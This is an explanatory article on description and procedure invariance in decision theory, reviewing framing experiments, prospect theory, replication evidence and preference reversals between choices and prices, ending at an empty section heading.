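# Description invariance and procedure invariance as standards of rational choice

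## What the two principles require

Description invariance requires that a rational person's preference between options stay the same however the options are worded. Procedure invariance requires that it stay the same whichever equivalent method is used to elicit it, such as asking the person for a price or for a choice. Economists relied on both principles long before psychologists began to test them.

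Wording can affect whether people accept a bet. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky asked 132 undergraduates whether they would accept a gamble with a 10% chance to win $95 and a 90% chance to lose $5, and whether they would pay $5 for a lottery ticket with a 10% chance to win $100 and a 90% chance to win nothing. These are the same bet, because a ticket holder who wins $100 is up $95 after paying for the ticket, and one who wins nothing is down $5. Yet 55 of the students gave different answers, and 42 of those 55 turned down the gamble but bought the ticket.

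### Preferences, frames and prices

To prefer A to B is to rank A above B. The economists Rubinstein and Salant describe preference as a mental attitude that a person can hold without facing a choice. For example, she may like one season better than another. Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so an investigator needs a way of asking about it, called an elicitation procedure. The investigator may ask the person to choose between two options, put a price on each, rate them on a scale, reject one, or fill in a missing amount so that she values the two options equally.

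A frame is one of several descriptions of the same decision problem. The gamble and the lottery ticket are two frames for one bet. Grüne-Yanoff (2016) recounts in *Framing* that Tversky and Kahneman first defined a frame differently, as the decision maker's own conception of the problem, which depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's norms and habits. Some philosophers also count elicitation procedures as frames. It helps to keep frames and procedures separate, because a new frame changes what the person reads, while a new procedure changes what the person has to do.

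Much of the evidence concerns bets and uses three quantities, which are expected value, utility and expected utility. The expected value of a bet is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. An 85% chance of $1,000 (otherwise nothing) has an expected value of 0.85 × $1,000 = $850, but Kahneman and Tversky report that most people prefer $800 for certain. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli explained such preferences by proposing that people weigh the subjective value, or "utility", of money rather than the money itself, and that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. The expected utility of a bet is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. If, for illustration, a person's utility is the square root of the sum won, the bet has an expected utility of 0.85 × √1,000, or about 26.9, and the sure $800 has a utility of √800, or about 28.3,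 so this person takes the $800.

The cash equivalent of a bet is the sum of money a person finds exactly as good as the bet. For the square-root chooser it is $722.50, the amount whose square root is about 26.9. Experimenters usually measure it by asking for the lowest price at which the person would sell the bet.

### Description invariance

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman state the principle that different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference. They add that if the decision maker would, on reflection, regard two characterizations as descriptions of the same problem, the two should lead her to the same choice "even without the benefit of such reflection".

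The clause makes the chooser's own considered view the test of whether two questions are equivalent, so an experimenter can't declare them equivalent and conclude that everyone who treats them differently violates the principle. The same test applies to quick, unreflective choices. A student who takes the ticket and refuses the gamble violates the principle even if she doesn't notice that they match, provided she would agree that they match if she thought about it.

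Kahneman and Tversky's 1984 formulation is close to this but easier to test. If people recognize two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them together, they should have the same preference when they see them separately. An experimenter can show people both versions side by side and ask whether they are equivalent. The phrase "on reflection" is harder to pin down, since it depends on how much people reflect and about what. There is also a real dispute over who finally decides what counts as equivalent.

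The economist Kenneth Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, used a term from logic, extensionality, for description invariance, the principle that a person's choice depends on the set of available options and not on how anyone describes that set. His example is a shopper's budget. Suppose she has $100, bread costs $2 and wine costs $10. If her money and both prices double, she can afford exactly the same baskets as before, and economists confidently conclude that she will buy the same one. This conclusion assumes that her decision stays the same when the description of her budget, in terms of prices and income, changes. Arrow points out that economists treat this assumption as an axiom.

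To write the principle down, one needs a symbol for the description. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, supply one. Let A be a menu of options, let f be a frame, and let C(A, f) be the option that the person picks from A under f. Description invariance then says:

C(A, f) = C(A, g), for every menu A and any two equivalent frames f and g.

Salant and Rubinstein use "frame" to cover more than wording. A frame is any observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway, such as the order of names on a ballot or the default option set by an online retailer. They warn against applying the notation when the extra information is relevant to that assessment. A matchmaker who picks one man for one woman and a different man for another is not showing a framing effect, because the woman is part of the outcome. The word "equivalent" in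 the formula has to exclude such cases, but the formula does not specify how to identify them.

A person who satisfies description invariance picks the same option from menu A under every frame. If she violates it, her choice varies with the frame, and an observer who didn't record the frames sees only that she picks different things from the same menu on different days. Salant and Rubinstein show that, without further assumptions, any such pattern of varying choice is compatible with a person who always picks the same option from a given menu within a given frame. Detecting a violation of description invariance therefore requires a record of how the options were described.

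### Procedure invariance

With prices as the second method of asking, the principle has an equally short form. Let M(B) be the price that a person puts on bet B, meaning her stated cash equivalent, and let X be any sum of money. Procedure invariance says:

she prefers B to X exactly when M(B) is greater than X.

She is also indifferent between them exactly when M(B) equals X. The square-root chooser, who prices her bet at $722.50, should keep the bet if offered $700 for it and sell if offered $800. If she names $722.50 and then gives up the bet for $700, her price and her choice imply different values for the bet.

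It follows that someone who prefers bet A to bet B should have a higher cash equivalent for A, which is the requirement most experiments test. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (2006) state it at the outset of *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, a reprint of a 1990 paper. If M(A) and M(B) are her cash equivalents for the two bets, she is indifferent between A and M(A), and between B and M(B). Since she prefers A to B, she also prefers M(A) to M(B) if her preferences are transitive. She prefers more money to less, so M(A) is the larger sum.

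The derivation relied on transitivity, the chaining of preferences, as well as procedure invariance. So when people choose one bet but put the higher price on the other, as they do in well-known experiments, the pattern alone does not show which assumption has failed. Arrow called this pattern "a flat contradiction to transitivity". Nine years later Luce (1990), in *Rational Versus Plausible Accounting Equivalences in Preference Judgments*, reported considerable doubt about that reading, because it assumes that a stated price is the amount at which the person would be indifferent in an actual choice.

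Theorists need such a principle because they take preference as a basic relation and leave it to the experimenter to connect that relation to something observable, such as choosing or pricing. If choosing and pricing produce different rankings, it is unclear which ranking the theory is about. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, goes further and asks in what sense preferences exist at all if different procedures order the options differently.

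### The unlisted axiom

Tversky and Kahneman rank four principles that underlie expected utility theory by normative appeal. Description invariance ranks highest, and the principle that theorists have found easiest to give up ranks lowest.

1. Cancellation: ignore any state of the world in which the options give the same outcome. If you prefer A to B, you should also prefer "A if it rains tomorrow" to "B if it rains tomorrow", since on a dry day you get nothing either way.
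2. Transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. Someone whose preferences run in a circle might pay for a series of swaps that brings her back to where she began.
3. Dominance: if one option is better in some state of the world and at least as good in every other, choose it.
4. Invariance: different descriptions of the same problem should yield the same preference.

By 1986, counterexamples by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg had led several theorists to drop cancellation, and others had dropped transitivity to make room for regret. Both groups wanted to save a single theory that would describe real choices and still count as rational, and both kept invariance. Tversky and Kahneman argue that this strategy fails for invariance, the principle at the top of the list. A theorist can relax cancellation and still claim to describe a rational person, but hardly anyone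 would accept that claim for a theory in which the person's choice depends on how the options are worded.

Luce drew up a somewhat different list of four principles, with indifference between formally equivalent framings as the last. He thought it the least plausible of the four as a description of what people do, and also the least studied. Tversky and Kahneman ranked the same principle first, but this doesn't conflict with Luce's view, because they ordered their principles by how binding they seem and he was asking how well people obey them.

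Despite the standing of description invariance, the classic axiomatisations did not state it explicitly. Grüne-Yanoff reviewed them, from von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944 to Savage and Jeffrey, and found no explicit axiom that the standard framing cases would violate. Theorists stated the axiom only after experimenters had found the framing effects.

The reason is that the theories are about objects that leave out how options are described. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give the usual definition of a choice function as a rule that assigns to each set of options the one that the person chooses. The rule's input is a set, which has no wording. Likewise, decision theorists usually represent a bet as a random variable, which amounts to a list of payoffs with their probabilities. The $95 gamble and the $5 ticket have the same list, so the theory treats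 them as one object and cannot represent a preference for one over the other. Luce warned that a theorist who represents bets this way either restricts the theory to one-stage bets or, if she applies it to bets with several stages, assumes a very strong principle of rationality without saying so.

### Two ways to comply

How could a chooser make sure of satisfying description invariance? Kahneman and Tversky could think of only two ways.

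One way to satisfy description invariance is to translate every problem into a single standard form, called a canonical representation, before evaluating it. For the opening pair of questions, the standard form might be the net change in the person's money, which is a 10% chance of gaining $95 and a 90% chance of losing $5. Both questions reduce to this form, so she gives the same answer to both. Business teachers give similar advice when they tell students to consider each decision in terms of total assets rather than gains and losses.

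In perception and language, people effortlessly reduce different versions of the same thing to a common form. A white circle seen at an angle in dim light still looks white and round, and listeners soon lose track of whether a speaker used the active or the passive voice. People don't do this automatically with the options in a choice, and doing it deliberately is hard. A full canonical form would combine the outcomes of all the decisions a person faces at the same time, which is more than intuition can manage even in simple problems. The right form isn't always obvious either. Kahneman and Tversky ask whether someone judging a public health measure should count deaths from all causes, deaths from disease, or deaths from the particular disease in question.

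The other way is to value outcomes and probabilities linearly, so that every dollar and every percentage point counts the same. The gamble is then worth 0.10 × 95 − 0.90 × 5 = $5, and the ticket is worth 0.10 × 100 − 5 = $5. No translation is needed, because the total is the same however the sums are split up. Someone might instead mind losing a dollar two and a half times as much as they enjoy winning one, but count a dollar paid as a price only at face value. For them, the gamble is worth 9.50 − 11.25 = −$1.75 and the ticket is still worth $5, so they refuse the gamble and buy the ticket. The multiplier is invented, but Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation of their result is that losses are more aversive than costs.

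The same probability can also be described in different ways. A 25% chance of reaching a final draw, followed by an 80% chance of winning the prize in that draw, is a 20% chance of the prize overall. A person who weights the prize by its probability gives it a weight of 0.20 under either description, but someone who gives extra weight to near-certainties may weight it differently depending on the description.

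Linear valuation guarantees invariance, but it requires a person to turn down the sure $800 for the 85% chance of $1,000, and hardly anyone since Bernoulli has thought that a rational person must do this. It also cannot be applied where outcomes have no natural unit. Expected utility theory combines the two methods. It is linear in probability but allows utility to be nonlinear in money, so the theorist must state every outcome in one standard form, usually the person's final wealth.

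### Rule, description and noise

A person can violate description invariance without being influenced by the frame, because people may carelessly give different answers to the same question when asked twice. For someone whose choices vary in this way, the principle is better stated as a requirement that her probability of picking a given option be the same under f as under g.

The opening experiment allows a rough check on whether the switches were random error. Of the 55 students who switched, 42 went one way and 13 the other. If they had merely slipped, and slips were equally likely on both questions, the split should have been about even. Fifty-five tosses of a fair coin would give a split this uneven well under once in a thousand tries. Kahneman and Tversky also reversed the order of the questions for half the students, so the order can't easily account for it. Some of the 55 may well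 have been guessing, and the other 77 students answered both questions alike. But the lean towards the ticket is systematic, and Tversky and Kahneman have this kind of pattern in mind when they call the deviations "too systematic to be dismissed as random error".

Systematic violations count against description invariance as a descriptive claim about how people choose, but not by themselves against it as a normative claim about how a rational person would choose, just as common mistakes in addition don't count against arithmetic. The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse. The economist Mark Machina objected that prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's own account of risky choice, was "unacceptable as a descriptive model" because it implied violations of dominance. A descriptive model only has to match how people actually choose, and Tversky and Kahneman replied that people had been observed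 committing those violations.

Economists expected behaviour to match the rule because people generally pursue their goals effectively, competition favours those who do it best, and the axioms are attractive. Tversky and Kahneman reply that each of these is an empirical claim that needs evidence in the case at hand. They conclude that no single theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate. Experiments support the descriptive half of that conclusion. They offer much less support for the normative half, mainly the intuition that changing the form of a problem without changing its outcomes should not change the choice, and the observation that every theorist had so far accepted this principle.

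## Changes of description that reverse choices

The best-known test of description invariance comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Program B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 people and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Of the students, 72% chose Program A.

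Another 155 students read the same story with the programs described by how many people would die. Under Program C, "400 people will die". Under Program D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 people would. Only 22% chose Program C, although it has the same outcome as Program A, in which 200 people live and 400 die. Programs B and D are also equivalent.

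Each student read only one version, so the experiment doesn't show which students would have switched. But if the two groups were alike, the fall from 72% to 22% means at least half the students would have answered differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

The pattern also appears when the stakes are money rather than lives. In their 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman told 126 people to assume that they were $300 richer than today, and offered them a sure gain of $100 or an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. The sure gain was chosen by 72%. They told another 128 people to assume that they were $500 richer, and offered them a sure loss of $100 or an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. In this group, 36% chose the sure loss. In both problems, the sure option leaves a person $400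 richer than today, and the gamble leaves her either $300 or $500 richer.

Regret can't explain the switch, because the final sums are the same in both problems. A person who gambles and ends up with $300 has the same reason in either problem to wish she had taken the $400. The larger starting sum doesn't explain it either. Tversky and Kahneman asked additional questions and found that changing people's initial wealth by $200 had little or no effect on their choices.

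### The reference point and the value function

Prospect theory explains these results by dividing a choice into two phases. In the framing phase, the person forms a working picture of the problem, including which outcomes count as gains and which as losses. In the evaluation phase, she values each option as she has pictured it and chooses the one with the highest value.

Her reference point is the neutral outcome from which she counts gains and losses. Describing the options in terms of people saved encourages her to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while describing them in terms of people dying encourages her to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

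The value function, v, then converts gains and losses into subjective value. The diminishing value that Bernoulli proposed for money applies in both directions from the reference point, so the second $100 gained or lost matters less than the first. A loss also weighs more than a gain of the same size, which would explain why people are reluctant to bet on a coin toss at even odds.

For a gamble that yields x with probability p and y with probability q, one of them a gain and the other a loss or nothing, the theory gives the overall value as:

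V = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

Here π(p) is a decision weight, the influence that a stated probability p has on the choice, which need not equal p. To isolate the effect of the value function v, we assume for now that π(p) = p. A 1992 paper by the same two psychologists gives typical numbers for v, with a gain of x having the value x^0.88 and a loss of x having the value −2.25 × x^0.88. With these numbers, the disease problem works out as follows.

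| Description | Sure option | Gamble | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 92.8 | Sure option |
| Lives lost | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −438.5 | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) = −417.7 | Gamble |

The choice flips even though the probabilities are undistorted. The multiplier of 2.25 does not affect the flip, because it applies equally to both options in the second row and cancels out. The flip comes only from the curvature, which gives a sure gain of 200 lives more than a third of the value of gaining 600 and makes a sure loss of 400 hurt more than two-thirds as much as losing 600. The same flip occurs with any positive exponent below 1. With an exponent of 1, the options tie under both descriptions.

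If a person used the same reference point whatever the wording, only one row of the table would apply to her and her choice wouldn't change. The theory can therefore explain the reversal only if the wording shifts the reference point, and it doesn't derive that shift from anything more basic. Tversky and Kahneman concede that they identified some common rules of framing without providing a formal theory of it. The theory also doesn't include an error rate. Read literally, with the same curve for everyone, it predicts that all the students would switch with the wording, yet 28% chose the gamble when the options were described as lives saved and 22% chose the certain deaths when they were described as deaths.

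Some psychologists think the value function is unnecessary here. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* describes an alternative based on fuzzy-trace theory, in which people compare the gist of the options instead of computing values. In the first version of the disease problem, the sure option sounds better because its description includes only people saved, while the gamble's includes the possibility that nobody is saved. In the second version, the gamble sounds better because its description includes the possibility that nobody dies, while the sure option's includes only deaths.

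Experiments by Anton Kühberger and his co-authors favour an account of this kind. The effect disappeared when they deleted part of the gamble's description, such as the statement that nobody may be saved. Prospect theory gives that outcome a value of zero, so deleting the statement should change nothing. The effect also disappeared when they completed the sure option by mentioning both the 200 and the 400. The first result is harder to explain with prospect theory than the second, because a defender can say that naming both numbers blurs the reference point. The first result also raises the question of whether the original descriptions gave readers the same information.

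### Choosing a worse combination

A person may reasonably prefer either program in the disease problem, and the only objection is that the preference changes with the description. In another problem from 1981, however, the framing led most people to choose an option that nobody wants when it is described plainly.

Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then make both. The first was between (A) a sure gain of $240 and (B) a 25% chance to gain $1,000. The second was between (C) a sure loss of $750 and (D) a 75% chance to lose $1,000. In the first decision 84% took the sure gain, and in the second 87% took the risky loss. Each person was in effect choosing one of four combinations. The most popular was A with D, which 73% chose, and the least popular was B with C, which 3% chose.

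Adding up the outcomes shows what these people chose:

- A and D: a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760.
- B and C: a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750.

The second combination is $10 better whether the person wins or loses, so it dominates the first. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 people the combinations in this added-up form, all of them chose B with C.

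The curved value function explains each choice taken separately. On the numbers used above, a sure $240 has a value of 124.3 and a quarter of the value of $1,000 is 109.1, so people choose A over B even though B has the higher expected value. In the second decision, before the multiplier for losses, the sure loss of $750 counts as 338.9 and the risky loss as 327.4, so people gamble. People go wrong by evaluating the decisions one at a time. The percentages fit this reading. If people's answers to the two decisions were unrelated, the share choosing both A and D would be 84% of 87%, or 73%, which is the share observed.

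People still made the error when real money was at stake, though the stakes were small. Tversky and Kahneman gave 126 new participants a version with amounts one-fiftieth the size and a one-in-ten chance of playing the chosen gambles for real. They also added a third decision with only positive outcomes, so that nobody would lose money overall. Of these participants, 60% chose the dominated combination and 6% chose the dominant one.

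### Marbles and decision weights

In the paired decisions, people had to add to find the better option. Tversky and Kahneman also produced a violation of dominance in a single choice between two lotteries. In each lottery, a person draws one marble from a box, and its colour determines what she wins or loses. The first pair of lotteries was A and B, and the second was C and D.

| Lottery | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
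|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 1%: lose $15 | 2%: lose $15 |
| B | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |
| C | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | none | 3%: lose $15 |
| D | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | none | 2%: lose $15 |

B is at least as good as A for every colour and better for green and blue. All 88 people who saw this pair chose B. C is the same lottery as A with the two $15 losses merged into one colour, and D is the same as B with the two $45 wins merged. Yet 58% of the 124 people who saw the second pair chose C. One participant in ten, selected at random, would play the chosen lottery for real. Most people also put a higher cash equivalent on C than on D, so the result didn't depend on asking people to choose.

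Nobody chose the inferior lottery in the first pair, but 58% did once the colours were merged. That change is more telling than the size of the majority, which isn't much more than guessing would produce. Merging the colours hid the dominance and also made the worse lottery, C, look attractive, because C has two ways to win and one way to lose, while D has the reverse.

Decision weights explain why the number of ways to win or lose matters. According to prospect theory, people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and high ones. Two small probabilities can therefore carry more weight separately than when combined. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 1% chance carries the weight of 4%, and that chances of 2%, 3%, 6% and 7% carry weights of 6%, 7%, 10% and 11%. Ignoring the curvature of the value function, B is worth more than A ($5.00 against $4.20), but C is worth more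 than D ($4.65 against $3.65). B and D are the same lottery, but merging its two winning colours lowers its weighted value by $1.35.

According to Tversky and Kahneman, people looking at the first pair notice that B dominates A and choose it without using these weights. They weigh outcomes only when they see no dominance. More generally, Tversky and Kahneman argue that people mostly obey the axioms of rational choice when it is obvious how the axioms apply, but often violate them when it isn't.

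The weight people give an outcome also depends on whether it looks certain. In a two-stage game, players had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began. Of 85 people, 74% chose the sure $30. Another 81 people chose directly between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30. These are the same two prospects, with the probabilities of the two stages multiplied together. Tversky and Kahneman call this the pseudocertainty effect. People ignore the first stage because their choice doesn't affect it, and then treat the $30 as certain although they have only a 25% chance of receiving it.

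### Surgery or radiation

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) ran the most cited medical experiment on framing, reported in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 outpatients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients survive each treatment, and others read how many die.

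| Out of 100 patients | Survival version | Mortality version |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after one year, 34 after five | 10 die during surgery or soon after, 32 die by the end of the first year, 66 by the end of five |
| Radiation | All live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year, 22 after five | None die during treatment, 23 die by the end of the first year, 78 by the end of five |

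According to Tversky and Kahneman, 18% of respondents chose radiation over surgery in the survival version, and 44% of 336 respondents did so in the mortality version. Most people therefore preferred surgery under both descriptions, but the majority was smaller in the mortality version. McNeil and colleagues found the shift in all three groups, and it was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than among the patients.

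The direction of the shift is surprising, because in the disease problem describing outcomes as deaths made people more willing to gamble. Here it made them less willing to accept surgery, the treatment with the immediate risk. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that the difference between a 10% and a 0% risk of dying seems larger than the difference between a 90% and a 100% chance of surviving. The value function used above gives the same result. Radiation's advantage during treatment is worth 100^0.88 − 90^0.88 = 5.1 when counted in survivors and 10^0.88 = 7.6 when counted in deaths, while surgery's advantage after five years falls from 7.1 to 6.3. (The multiplier for losses would raise both of the death figures by the same factor.) The same value function can therefore predict more risk-taking in one problem and more caution in another, depending on which numbers are close to zero.

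Another explanation is that people misread the mortality version. Its figures are cumulative, so the 32 deaths in the first year include the 10 during surgery. Someone who treats each figure as separate will count 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths among 100 patients. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, first repeated the experiment with 150 students of medicine, statistics and other subjects in Milan. In the survival version 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% in the mortality version, a much larger gap than in the original experiment. Several students complained that the figures added up to more than 100.

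Macchi and Zulato then rewrote the figures so that they could be added, as in "10 will die during treatment, 22 more will have died by one year". The gap vanished, with 73.3% choosing surgery in the survival version and 71.1% in the mortality version. In a further study, 430 people read only about deaths, in one of three formats. With cumulative figures, 17.0% chose surgery and about half said the numbers were wrong. With additive figures, 68.5% chose surgery, and with deaths listed separately for each interval, 59.1% did.

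These results show that misreading alone can produce a large framing effect, but not that it produced all of the original one. Only 45 people read each additive version, so the difference between the versions has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Macchi and Zulato put the original gap at 17 points, with 75% choosing surgery in one version and 58% in the other, and their experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. Their figures differ from Tversky and Kahneman's, probably because the original study had several conditions and the two summaries pool them differently. Earlier experiments that listed deaths by interval had mixed results. Almashat and colleagues still found a framing effect in 2008 and Tengs did not in 1987, both with small samples.

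It is also unclear how much framing affects treatment choices in the clinic. *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world* (1989) reports no significant association between how physicians framed outcomes and which treatments patients chose. However, the physicians tended to frame outcomes in much the same way for everyone, which left too little variation to detect an effect. Patients who are given both survival and mortality figures may not make choices midway between those of patients given only one set. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants who saw both sets leaned towards surgery, as did those who saw only survival figures, while those who saw only mortality figures did not.

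### Framing a gamble and framing a quality

Psychologists use the term risky-choice framing for problems like the disease problem, where the options differ in risk and the description presents their outcomes as gains or losses. In attribute framing, which is simpler, the investigator describes one quality of one thing in positive or negative terms, such as calling ground beef 80% lean or 20% fat, and asks people how good it is. There is no gamble to accept or refuse, so theories about attitudes to risk don't apply. The usual explanation for the difference in ratings is that "lean" has good associations and "fat" has bad ones.

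The cancer problem falls between these types. The treatments differ in risk, but the positive description makes the treatment with the immediate risk more attractive, much as calling beef "lean" makes it more attractive.

The evidence on attribute framing is more limited. Dolgopolova and colleagues (2021) pooled 25 studies of food and found that positive descriptions considerably improved people's attitudes (d = 0.82) but had almost no effect on what they intended to do (d = 0.05), where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Poor and Isaac (2023) found that the framing effect shrinks or disappears when people can taste the product.

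A change of reference point can also matter when no risk is involved. The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students whether rich parents should get a larger tax exemption for their children than poor parents, and they said no. But when he took a two-child family as the normal case and described childless couples as paying a premium, the students wanted the premium to be larger for the rich than for the poor. The exemption and the premium describe the same difference in tax, so the students had endorsed incompatible tax tables.

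Some results that look like framing effects involve descriptions that aren't equivalent. *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (American College of Physicians, 2011) summarized research in which a treatment seemed most beneficial when people read the relative reduction in deaths and least beneficial when they read absolute survival rates. Doctors were as susceptible as patients. But a treatment can halve mortality by cutting it from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, and the relative figure alone doesn't distinguish these cases. A person who responds differently to the two statistics may have learned different things from them.

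### How well the effects replicate

The disease problem has replicated better than many famous findings in psychology, although the effect is usually smaller than in the original study. Klein and colleagues ran it in the Many Labs replication project (2014) and obtained d = 0.60. They combined the results of all the participating laboratories, so selective publication can't have inflated the figure. An effect of this size roughly corresponds to 64% of one group choosing the sure option against 36% of the other.

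In the largest test, Im and Chen (2022) analysed answers from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. They found an effect of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.66) on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two percentages. The original 72% and 22% give about 1.05 on the same measure, so the replications support an effect a little over half as large as the original.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, consistently find the effect, but their estimates of its size differ. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis covered about 30,000 participants in a wide range of framing experiments and gave d = 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended it in 2018 with a correction for unpublished results, and the estimate rose to 0.52. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 across kinds of task. For problems modelled closely on the disease problem, a 1999 analysis found that 63% of people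 took the sure gain and 41% took the sure loss. On average, the majority choice still reverses, but by a much narrower margin than in 1981.

DeKay and colleagues (2022) tested whether the effect depends on details of the original story, such as its 600 lives and its probabilities in thirds. They varied many features at once, using problems about human lives, animals, crops or money, with different quantities, 13 different probabilities and several layouts. The framing effect appeared across nearly all of these variations and averaged about 26 percentage points.

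Framing also affects moral judgements. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, and found an effect of d = 0.50 in studies where each person saw one version. They found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

### Seeing one description or both

Most of these experiments use a between-subjects design, in which each person reads one description and the experimenter compares groups. This prevents people from noticing that the descriptions are equivalent and adjusting their answers, but it measures only the net shift in choices. If some people would switch in one direction and others in the opposite direction, their switches offset each other and the comparison understates how many people are inconsistent.

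In a within-subjects test, Tversky and Kahneman gave 205 people both the two-stage game and its multiplied-out equivalent, along with a third problem, in varying orders. About half of them (104) answered the two equivalent problems differently. Of these, 83 took the $30 in the two-stage game and the $45 gamble in the other version, and 21 did the opposite. The net shift was 62 people, or 30 percentage points, almost the same as the 32-point difference between separate groups. Seeing both versions did little to make people consistent, perhaps because few noticed that the problems were equivalent.

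Doctors behaved similarly. Tversky and Kahneman gave 72 doctors at a California Medical Association meeting a version of the problem about tumours, with years of life in place of money. One treatment offered a longer expected life and the other a better chance of surviving the first month. Of the doctors who chose the treatment with the longer expected life when they saw the overall probabilities, 56% switched to the safer treatment when the same probabilities appeared in two stages.

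A within-subjects design can also show whose choices depend on the wording. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, includes a 2011 study by Woodhead in which people considered surgery and radiation under both descriptions. Those who based their decision on the figures in the scenario, rather than on personal experience, chose surgery significantly more often when the figures were about survival. People who ignore the figures have little reason to respond to how they are worded.

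## Choosing and pricing produce different rankings

Most tests of procedure invariance keep the wording of the options the same and change the task. People first choose between two bets and later put a price on each. Many choose one bet but put the higher price on the other.

### A prediction from 1968

In *Relative Importance of Probabilities and Payoffs in Risk Taking*, a reprint of their 1968 monograph, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2006) studied how people combine the four numbers that describe a simple bet: the probability of winning, the amount to win, the probability of losing and the amount to lose. According to Slovic's later summary, probabilities had the most influence on people's choices and on their ratings of how attractive a bet was, while amounts of money had the most influence on their prices. If people liked a bet, their prices depended mainly on the amount to win, and if they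 disliked it, on the amount to lose.

These correlations didn't show that anyone had ranked the same two bets in opposite orders, but they suggested how to make that happen. An experimenter could offer two bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a larger prize. Someone who looks mainly at the chances when choosing and at the prize when pricing will choose the first bet and put a higher price on the second.

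Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, give this example:

- P-bet: a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1.
- $-bet: a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

The two bets have expected values of $3.95 and $3.94, which give almost no reason to prefer either one. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted that many people who chose the P-bet would price the $-bet higher. They had no reason to expect the opposite reversal, in which a person chooses the $-bet but prices the P-bet higher.

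### Selling prices and buying prices

In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in 12 such pairs. After each choice, they rated how strongly they preferred the chosen bet on a four-step scale from "slight" to "very strong". About an hour later, after other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Nobody played any bets for money. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the results for six pairs that had no bets in common, and the other six gave almost identical results.

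The students chose the P-bet about half the time, yet 70% of them never priced a P-bet above the $-bet paired with it. Of the 173 students, 127 made the predicted reversal every time they chose a P-bet, later putting a higher price on the $-bet. 144 students never made the opposite reversal.

The strength ratings are evidence against indifference as an explanation for the reversals. A student who is indifferent between two bets may choose either without contradicting her prices, but the ratings averaged 2.94 on a scale where 1 was "slight" and 4 was "very strong", and 65% of the students never used "slight". Students who chose a P-bet and later reversed had rated their preference at 3.10 on average, compared with 3.06 for those whose prices agreed with their choice.

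The second experiment asked for buying prices, the most a student would pay to play each bet. It used 49 pairs, again with imaginary payoffs, and the results cover 66 students. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected fewer reversals because people ask more to sell a bet than they offer to buy it, and selling prices can exceed expected value by more for the $-bet. Hardly anyone would ask much more than $3.95 for a 99% chance of $4, but people may ask far more than expected value for a bet with a $16 prize. In the first experiment, selling prices for $-bets averaged $3.56 above expected value, while buying prices in the second were slightly below it.

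The predicted reversal did become less common, following 51% of P-bet choices compared with 83% in the first experiment. The opposite reversal became more common, but 46 of the 66 students still made predicted reversals at a higher rate than opposite ones.

A buying price is also a weaker test of procedure invariance. Someone who pays $3 for a bet receives each of its outcomes minus $3, so the outcomes she is pricing differ from those she chose between. If her utility function is suitably curved, she can choose one bet and offer more for the other without inconsistency. Lichtenstein and Slovic acknowledge this, but note that reversals were more frequent with selling prices, where expected utility theory doesn't allow them.

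The 49 pairs also varied enough to show which features of the bets influenced choices and prices. Students chose the P-bet 73% of the time when the $-bet had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the P-bet did. The difference in losses had no comparable effect on prices. The ratio between the two prizes predicted how many students priced the $-bet higher (a correlation of 0.55) but was unrelated to how many chose the P-bet (−0.03). The probabilities varied too little across pairs to test their influence in the same way.

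### Paying people to price honestly

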